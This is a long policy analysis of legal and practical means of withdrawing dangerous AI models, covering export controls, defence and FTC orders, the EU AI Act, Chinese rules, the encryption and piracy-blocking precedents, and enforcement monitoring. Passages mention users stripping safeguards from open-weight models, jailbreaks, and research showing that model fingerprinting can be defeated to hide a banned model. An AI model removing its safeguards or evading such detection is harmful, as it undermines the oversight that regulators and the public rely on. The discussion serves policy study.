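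Amodei also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using common materials, while a vaccine would take years to produce and distribute. The signatories' examples do not answer this point because they come mostly from software, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days. However, Amodei does not show that current open models can give such help, and the statement leaves that question to testing.

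Critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its business. David Sacks suggested that it was using safety concerns to do so, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the company wants to ban everything that makes open models good. Masnick regards distillation as learning rather than theft, and considers Anthropic a poor judge of the matter because it downloaded pirated books to train its own models. Anthropic settled a lawsuit over those books for $1.5 billion.

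Masnick is partly right about the effect. If controls on chips and distillation worked, Chinese developers would publish weaker models, although anyone could still download them. Mandatory testing could go further. If testers assumed that users would strip out a model's safeguards, an open model might fail where an equally capable hosted model passed. The rule would then amount to a ban on publishing the most capable weights, even though it applied to everyone. But the point about pirated books shows at most that Anthropic is inconsistent, and has no bearing on whether distillation helps dangerous abilities spread.

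### Who would gain or lose

Axios observes that how a company makes its money helps predict its position on open weights. The effects of a government restriction also depend on what it covers.

| Company | How it earns money from AI | Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Limits on all powerful open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Loses some demand | Loses more demand |
| Hugging Face | Hosts and distributes models | Loses popular models | Loses more of them |
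| DoorDash | Uses models in its delivery business | Pays to switch | Pays to switch, with fewer replacements |
| Reflection AI | Develops American open-weight models | Loses competitors | May be unable to publish its best models |
| OpenAI | Mainly sells hosted models | Loses cheap competitors | Loses more competitors, but can publish less itself |
| Anthropic | Sells hosted models | Loses cheap competitors | Loses more competitors |
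| Moonshot | Sells hosted access and licences to large hosts | Loses American customers | Loses American customers |

Anthropic risks losing business customers to cheaper models, a risk that Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, called "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Nvidia benefits when there are more models because they increase demand for its chips, and Amodei's proposed export controls would reduce its sales. The Chinese developers also have commercial reasons for giving their models away. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, explains that Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud service, and that Moonshot's income from hosted access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3.

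These interests are a reason to check the companies' evidence, but they do not show who is right. GM and the large refiners both had money at stake in lead. GM was wrong about lead's safety in 1925, but the medical evidence supported the refiners who defended the limits in 1982. The statement also rejects a ban that it acknowledges would shield American AI companies from competition, which counts in Amodei's favour. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies.

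Independent evidence is the best way to settle such disputes. Regulators in the 1920s had to rely heavily on research that the industry paid for or controlled. One of the main lessons Bridbord and Hanson drew from their later work on lead was the importance of independent scientists and peer-reviewed studies. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI could provide independent evidence about AI, provided they can publish results that developers dislike.

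Companies would also be more willing to accept limits that applied to their rivals too. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Willison notes that intense competition was one of their concerns.

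An American rule could apply equally to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, much as the lead limits did to American refiners. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The rule would not give these companies a replacement product to sell or protect them from competition with one another. They would have little reason to support it unless China imposed similar limits on all of them.

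## The legal power to order a withdrawal

When companies refuse to withdraw a capability, a government needs a legal power to make them. It may want a provider to end a service, a platform to delete a file, a business to stop using a model, or a private person to give up a copy. American, European and Chinese officials can act against providers and businesses in some circumstances. The powers they have used on AI so far do little about a copy on a private person's computer.

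### Export law and published weights

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. But the regulations exclude software and technology published without restrictions on further sharing. If a developer posts weights for anyone to download, nobody ordinarily needs a licence to send them abroad. Harvard Law Review traces this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exception is also practical, since requiring a licence to send a file is pointless when the recipient can download it.

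In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but it exempted published weights. Gomes quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted models fine-tuned with a small fraction of the original computing power, which includes almost all derivatives. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

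The word "currently" left room for a stricter rule later. Officials could require an American developer to get a licence before publishing a dangerous model, while there were still no public copies to recall. They would have much less power over Z.ai, which publishes from China.

Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Companies need a licence to send controlled American goods and technology to anyone on the list. The listing does not stop an American from downloading GLM-5.3, because the download brings technology into the country.

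### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

A customer in Paris who uses Claude gets cross-border access to a capability but not possession of the technology, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out. Lawyers disagree about whether providing that access counts as an export.

The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without the usual public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what such a letter could control. The model's weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would therefore mainly affect the company's foreign staff, some of whom might be the people who could fix the fault.

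Officials could instead try to control dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. But to justify banning all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The June letter named the models themselves. For foreign nationals inside the United States, it relied on a rule that treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a question releases a model:

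- In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- It has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.
- The rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The last point weakens the government's best reply, that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a hosted model one.

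Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and officials who fear that a jailbreak will give foreigners hacking abilities can reasonably stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a good reason to have an emergency power, but it does not show that Congress granted one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the House did so because existing law had not traditionally covered such use.

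A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling less urgent. Until a court or Congress settles whether such orders are lawful, a provider that receives such a letter must obey it or risk criminal penalties. Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the order worked despite its doubtful legal basis.

The order also created work for Anthropic's customers. If an American bank had built Fable 5 into its coding tool and an Indian engineer used the tool in the bank's Texas office, that could be an export to India under the government's reading. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises companies to trace every internal tool that might call a restricted model, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically.

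Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary because officials had no agreed test or threshold. A provider cannot prepare for an order if it doesn't know what would trigger one.

### Banning use inside the United States

Congress has already ordered one withdrawal of AI models, within the military. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Defense Department from acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and certain other companies. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The department must also remove covered AI from its existing systems and devices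 (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025).

The ban extends to contractors while they work on defence or intelligence contracts. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares it with the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment. The government can enforce a rule like this more easily than a general ban, because contractors want to keep their contracts.

The definition of covered AI may be a weakness. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarises it as AI developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer, High Flyer's associates, or companies that are on certain lists or under foreign influence. The definition is easy to apply to DeepSeek's own models. Applying it is harder when an American company has trained a DeepSeek model further and sells it under a new name, because someone has to decide which company developed the product.

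A narrow definition of a derivative would let suppliers avoid a ban by retraining a model slightly, while a broad one could catch American models trained on Chinese models' outputs, such as Inkling. The first thing to assess in section 1651 of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, or in the separate China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), is therefore how it treats derivatives. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed one version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The two chambers must agree on a single text before a provision in either version can become law.

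A 2019 executive order also lets the Commerce Department block transactions by ordinary businesses in information technology from foreign adversaries. In June 2024 the department used it to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and from late September it banned updates as well. People could legally keep using copies they had already installed. The ban still made many of those copies less useful, since antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates, but model weights keep working without them.

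A similar order against Chinese models could face a further legal obstacle. The executive order relies on a 1977 emergency powers law that protects the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. Model weights released for free might be protected too. Congress could avoid this problem with a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law, which barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app but did not penalise its users.

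Trump administration officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This is milder than a ban and would discourage use without angering industry or Beijing as much as new restrictions would. It might also make hidden use easier to measure, but companies could still keep the models.

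### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording to make it more precise.

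The court test would protect providers from orders like the one in June, since a judge would see the government's evidence. But the process could be too slow for open weights. People copied WizardLM-2 within hours, so a court that ruled a week after a release could stop the developer from distributing the model but could not recover the copies. To prevent copying, the government would need to see the model before publication and have time to go to court.

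It could also be difficult to prove that harm is "imminent." The government may know that a model can help someone make a weapon without knowing of anyone who plans to use it. A judge who read the word strictly might not block the model until someone was already preparing an attack.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has made companies destroy models they built with misused data. It brings these cases under laws against unfair or deceptive business practices and laws protecting children's privacy, and usually settles them.

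The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' photos, as well as photos from the closed accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

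In 2023, the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its face recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The company had used face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and its system often flagged innocent people.

These are true recalls, because they reach copies that the companies already hold. But the FTC orders them on the grounds that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use, and that argument would not apply to a dangerous model trained on lawful data. The FTC could make an American developer delete its own copy of an open-weight model and contact known recipients, but strangers who downloaded the weights would not be parties to the settlement, so it would not bind them.

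### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal more narrowly than everyday usage does, as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If a company had sold a diagnostic system to 40 hospitals, a withdrawal would stop it from supplying the next hospital, and a recall would also stop the first 40 from using theirs.

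National authorities can order either measure against a system that breaks the rules, usually with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

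Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission could therefore ask the developer of a very large open-weight model to take it down, although downloaded copies would remain.

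Modified models are a larger gap. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission said that someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that, so most people who do it would not have a provider's duties. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from its obligations on users.

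### China's domestic rules and draft export list

China has direct powers over domestic AI services. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that providers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a model to the public. Providers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. These rules were designed for public services and are harder to apply to someone running a downloaded copy in private.

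On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreign access to one through a website, app or programming interface. This is almost the reverse of the American position in June, when officials treated remote access to Fable 5 as an export.

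The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so China could not use it to withdraw Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The ministry also says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing, which suggests that at least some new releases would need a licence. If the final rules require a licence before a developer publishes powerful weights, Chinese officials could stop the next model from becoming available worldwide. American officials have no comparable power over Chinese developers.

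The ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. It might also use the power to protect commercial secrets or gain leverage in trade talks, so other governments could not assume that it would block the models that worry them most.

### The encryption case

The US government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s is the closest legal precedent for controlling model weights. Until 1996, American law put strong encryption on the same control list as weapons. Companies needed a State Department licence to export it, and could usually get approval for mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

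A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit ones. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to distrust the American software they were allowed to buy.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let people with an ordinary computer encrypt their email strongly. The Senate was considering a measure that urged communications companies to give the government access to readable messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have PGP before the measure could pass. Supporters posted the program on the internet and electronic bulletin boards, and copies soon appeared abroad.

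The Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether this was an illegal export. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and the investigation could not get it withdrawn, though it could frighten other programmers.

The rules also treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption source code, but refused permission for a disk with the same code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this in 1997, when volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a new version's source code and rebuilt the program from them.

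### The Bernstein and Junger rulings

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to do so. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government was restricting speech.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They also objected to the licensing procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and lacked adequate review by a court. They did not decide whether object code, which people can't readily understand, would have the same protection.

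The court withdrew this ruling a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger group never ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In his case, a different appeals court ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes a computer do something, the court held that the government could regulate it under a less demanding test than the one for laws aimed at opinions. The rule had to serve an important interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new regulations.

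Gomes writes that courts have consistently protected code as speech and that limits on publishing it face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. The cases don't support such a strong claim, because the better-known of the two rulings no longer stands and the other applied a less demanding test.

### Why the government gave way

The government loosened the controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for authorities to recover keys. Officials dropped that condition in 1998 and allowed stronger products for banks and some other industries. In January 2000 they let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review, and let programmers publish encryption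 source code online if they notified the government.

The lawsuits added pressure, but commercial arguments were probably at least as important. As with GPS, companies had more to gain from ending the restriction than from keeping it. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American ones complained of losing business, and online shopping needed secure payments. The controls had also led Netscape to weaken its browser's encryption from 128 bits to 40 bits in the version it offered abroad.

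The government never banned Americans from using strong encryption at home, so the case is better evidence about stopping exports than about making people give up software they already use.

### Whether weights are speech

People can easily copy model weights or get them from foreign developers, as they could with encryption software. The legal argument that encryption code is protected speech applies less well to weights, because people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks.

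*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. At 4 bits per parameter, each of GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights could be printed as one hexadecimal digit. With 3,000 characters on a page, the weights would fill about 107 million pages, and no reader could follow them as Bernstein's colleagues could follow Snuffle.

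Others writing in Lawfare argue that language models deserve the strongest protection because developers make them from human expression, but something made from speech is not necessarily speech itself. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot may give an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at the company holds, so it is hard to see its answers as one person communicating with another. The article accepts, however, that the First Amendment could limit some laws on weights. For example, a ban on models that criticised the president would be an attempt to control opinions, whatever the legal status of the weights.

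Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because a government that omitted these protections could spend years defending its licensing system in court and then have it struck down.

The faults that the judges in *Bernstein* found in the licensing rules suggest what such protections should include. A law could require a developer to submit a model for testing before publishing its weights, and give the agency 30 days to decide whether to allow publication. The agency would have to apply a published test for a specific harm, such as help with making biological weapons, and could not refuse permission because it disliked opinions in the model's output. It would have to justify any refusal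 promptly to a judge.

These protections would also help with the problems in the Fable 5 order, since the developer would know the test in advance and could challenge the result. They would make licensing slower and might force officials to reveal some evidence about dangerous abilities, although a judge could review that evidence in private. Requiring a licence before publication would avoid the delay that makes a court order weak against weights already online. It would not affect models that foreign developers had already published.

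### Powers, targets and gaps

| Power | Status | What it can reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force; their use on hosted access is disputed | An American provider's service and unpublished weights | Published weights |
| US controls on foreign technology | In force; not yet tested on open weights | Sales, services and updates from foreign adversaries | Existing copies; possible protection for informational materials |
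| US defence ban on covered AI | In force | Military systems and contractors' work for the military | Derivatives and other users |
| FTC deletion orders | In use since 2019 | A company's own models, and sometimes its partners' copies | Models built on lawful data; unknown recipients |
| Anthropic's proposed court test | Draft bill | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Copies made before the ruling |
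| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Downloaded copies and most derivatives |
| China's rules on AI services | In force | Public services in China | Private copies |
| China's draft export list | Proposed in October 2026 | Restricted technology leaving China | Technology already public; remote access |
| Licensing with free-speech protections | Vagle's proposal | Weights that developers want to publish | Weights already published, especially abroad |

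## Enforcing a withdrawal and keeping it in force

A government that orders a withdrawal has to detect violations and respond to them, possibly for decades. For digital files, the closest historical evidence comes from film piracy, where courts tried to block access to copies that nobody could recall.

### Blocking piracy sites

British courts began ordering internet providers to block piracy websites in 2011. The blocks made films harder to reach from Britain but did not remove them from the internet. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking. In 2012 six providers with 98% of the market blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They blocked another 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more a year later.

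For the last round, the researchers had the browsing records of 24,620 people who had agreed to let a company track their computers. Because the blocks affected the whole country, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them, whom the blocks would barely affect. If the heavy users changed their habits more after the blocks began, the blocks were probably the cause. For the two earlier rounds, the tracking company released only averages for ten groups of users.

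| Round | Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid legal sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 | Fell by 80–95% | Rose for torrent sites | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fell by 80–90% | Fell for file-storage sites, but not for torrent sites | Rose by 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fell by 88% | Fell | Rose by 7–12% |

After the first block, people moved to other torrent sites, and some turned to VPNs, as Italians did when their government blocked ChatGPT. After the larger blocks, some people pirated less and paid for films instead. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks brought legal streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers in Great Britain, or 2% to 3% of Netflix's British growth that year.

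The most committed pirates cut back but didn't stop. In the 2014 sample, 122 people had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month. Their visits to piracy sites of all kinds fell from about 264 a month to 78, while their visits to paid sites rose from one to about three. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for a few unusually busy months tend to return to normal afterwards.

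Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked because finding and learning to use another site takes effort. Fear of the law is a less likely explanation, since it should also have reduced visits to torrent sites in 2013, but visits fell only at the file-storage sites. People often reach those sites through pages of links, and the blocks covered some of those pages.

The research programme receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which has an interest in blocking. The researchers say that nobody outside the team had any control over the work, and their finding that blocking one site failed was probably unwelcome to the industry. A more serious limitation is that they followed people for only three months after each round, and pirates may have found new sites later.

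### Cheap legal services

Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block. By the time of the later blocks, more people knew about it, and a subscription cost £6.99 to £9.99 a month. The 2012 block may therefore have had a weak effect partly because people lacked attractive legal services, and the study cannot fully separate this effect from that of the number of sites blocked.

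Free services may have helped too. TorrentFreak (2020) reports research on 2014 data in which blocking increased viewing on free legal sites, such as those of the BBC and Channel 5, by 10% and visits to paid sites by 6%.

Someone blocked from pirating a film that is on Netflix can watch the same film there. Most users of a withdrawn AI model could likewise find a close, permitted substitute, but someone who wanted the model for a forbidden purpose could not, so blocking would be less likely to change that person's behaviour.

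### Closing one repository or many

If Hugging Face alone deleted a model, the result would probably resemble the Pirate Bay block. Most people who wanted the model would look on ModelScope or GitHub instead. Something similar happened with the models that Civitai banned, which soon reappeared on Hugging Face. If all the large repositories deleted the model on the same day, and internet providers blocked the best-known sites that still offered it, more people would give up, because a casual user would have to learn to use BitTorrent or trust a file from a stranger.

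The effect would still be weaker than it was for films, because people who pirate films keep looking for new ones, while someone who wants a model needs to find it only once. Suppose blocking makes four out of five searches fail. A person who looks for 50 films a year would find about 10, so the block would prevent most of their piracy. But a person who makes five separate attempts to find one model would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting it.

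A government that blocks model repositories should also expect to keep adding to its blocklist. Pirates can copy a blocked site to a new address, and by April 2015 British courts had ordered blocks on more than 125 sites.

### How scientists noticed the CFC-11 violation

Enforcement is easier when a violation leaves a trace that outsiders can measure. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report how much CFC they make, and according to those reports, production of CFC-11 had ended by 2010. Scientists expected the gas's concentration in the air to fall faster each year, even though old foam and cooling equipment still leaked it, but from 2013 the decline slowed.

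Two monitoring networks had been measuring CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists know roughly how quickly the gas breaks down, so they could calculate how much new gas would explain the slower fall in its concentration. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), announced that emissions in 2014–16 had been 25% above their 2002–12 average (NOAA, *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*).

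The remote sites could not show where the gas came from. For *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie in the path of pollution from the mainland. They then used wind models to trace the polluted air back to its source. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the source of the rest, because there are too few monitoring stations near other possible sources.

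Even the stations in Korea and Japan could not identify a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had identified factories in China. Its *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces that used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. According to EIA, Chinese officials then found illegal production and began enforcement, and a plastics industry association urged companies to boycott the banned chemicals.

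NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the results.

| Period | World emissions, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| During the violation | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with prompting the Chinese crackdown. That is probably right, but measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was falling during 2017–18, so part of the decline may have begun before the announcement.

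NOAA estimates that foam made during the years of illegal production contains between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will slowly escape however well China enforces the ban.

The scientists needed about five years to notice the violation, establish that it was real and announce it, even with the monitoring networks already running. Emissions then fell sharply within about a year. A withdrawal that depends on monitoring therefore needs funding that lasts longer than public interest in the problem. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was one of the smallest in decades, but that the World Meteorological Organization is losing ground stations that track the ozone layer's recovery. These are not necessarily the stations that measure CFC-11, but governments could make the same mistake with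 any withdrawal and stop looking for violations because there have been few lately.

### Looking for private use of a model

A model running on a private server releases nothing that a distant monitoring station could measure. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, but investigators could not tell from its electricity use whether it was running a banned model, a permitted one or something other than AI. They would have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

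An audit is most reliable when the auditors can examine the company's machines. They can use hashes to find exact copies of the banned model and compare weights to find altered ones. The House committees that investigated Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash relied largely on what the companies gave them, so they would have had difficulty finding a model that a company did not know about or chose not to mention. A regulator would need the power to inspect, and penalties large enough to deter companies from refusing. It would also need a list of companies to inspect, which would not include criminal groups.

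A regulator could learn about many customers at once by asking hosting companies that sell access by the token which models they run and who pays for them. Hosting records reveal less about customers who rent whole machines. The American chip rule of November 2026 does not fill this gap, because it requires overseas data centres to identify their users but not the models those users run.

Investigators can also try to identify the model behind a product by questioning it, because models differ in their wording and in how they respond to odd requests. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) could tell 42 versions of language models apart with over 95% accuracy using as few as eight questions. That is accurate enough to be useful against a company that has merely failed to declare its model.

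Fingerprinting, which is meant to prove that a product contains a particular model, is less useful against somebody who is trying to hide the model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods and defeated all of them while keeping the model useful. Many of these methods were designed to protect developers' ownership, but a regulator using them to enforce a ban would face the same kind of evasion.

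Even a fairly accurate test can wrongly flag many products when few contain the banned model. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 products, of which 20 contain it. If the test catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will correctly flag 19 products and wrongly flag about 20. A result like this could justify an audit, but a regulator shouldn't fine anyone based on it.

None of these methods would find a person who runs a model at home and shows nobody the results. Investigators would usually learn of this use only from its effects, as they did when an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model against South Korean financial institutions. Image generators are somewhat easier to monitor because people share the pictures and investigators can count them.

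### Bans on tools for making abuse images

The United Kingdom has gone further than most countries by making it a crime to possess an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The Act became law on 29 April, and the maximum sentence for the offence is five years in prison.

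The Act treats "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate pictures of real people, less severely. Its section on *Purported intimate image generators* covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a tool, but not possessing one. The maximum sentence is three years, according to the law firm Lawtons.

| Action | Tool for child sexual abuse images | Nudification tool |
|---|---|---|
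| Making or adapting it | Offence | Offence |
| Supplying or offering it | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing it | Offence | Not covered by this offence |

Unlike most of the powers over AI models, the possession offence applies to a copy on a private computer. Police can enforce it without monitoring everyone's computer, because they can look for the tool when they search a suspect's devices for abuse images. The Act also lets border officers require people they reasonably suspect of carrying such images to unlock their devices. Someone who kept the tool would therefore run a continuing risk of discovery, even if the chance on any particular day was small.

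The offence also applies only to something "made or adapted" for creating abuse images, which would include a small add-on trained for that purpose. A general image generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably falls outside it, although some people use it to make such images. This limit protects the many people who use such generators lawfully, but it also leaves offenders with the base model, which they can use to make another add-on.

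A similar ban would be harder to write for a model like GLM-5.3, which programmers and security teams use for legitimate work. Parliament could ban possession of an abuse-image tool because hardly anyone has a good reason to own one. A ban on possessing a general model with strong hacking ability would need exceptions for defenders, and police would have to decide whether each person who claimed an exception was telling the truth.

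EU law has focused more on the images than on the tools. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise sharing fake intimate images made without consent. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted mainly for child sexual abuse, as part of revising an older directive. In 2026 EU lawmakers also agreed to extend the AI Act's bans to AI systems that generate abuse images or non-consensual intimate images. That change should put pressure on companies that sell such tools in Europe, but the AI Act regulates products and their use in business, so it is less suited to finding a file on somebody's home computer.

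There is no good evidence yet of how well these laws work. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This shows that the problem is growing, but not that the British ban failed, because the images may come from anywhere in the world and the charity may have become better at finding them.

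The possession offence may also not have been in force during those months. Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, wrote that the Act would take effect on 29 June. But in August, an official copy of *Sexual offences and offenders*, the part of the Act containing section 72, still marked that section as "prospective", meaning it had not yet begun to apply. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new nudification tool offences only on 15 October. A fair test would need at least a year of prosecutions and some measure of how easily people in Britain could still find the tools.

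### Departures from the landmine treaty

Governments can also reverse a withdrawal they once enforced. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which keep killing civilians long after a war ends. More than 160 countries joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines.

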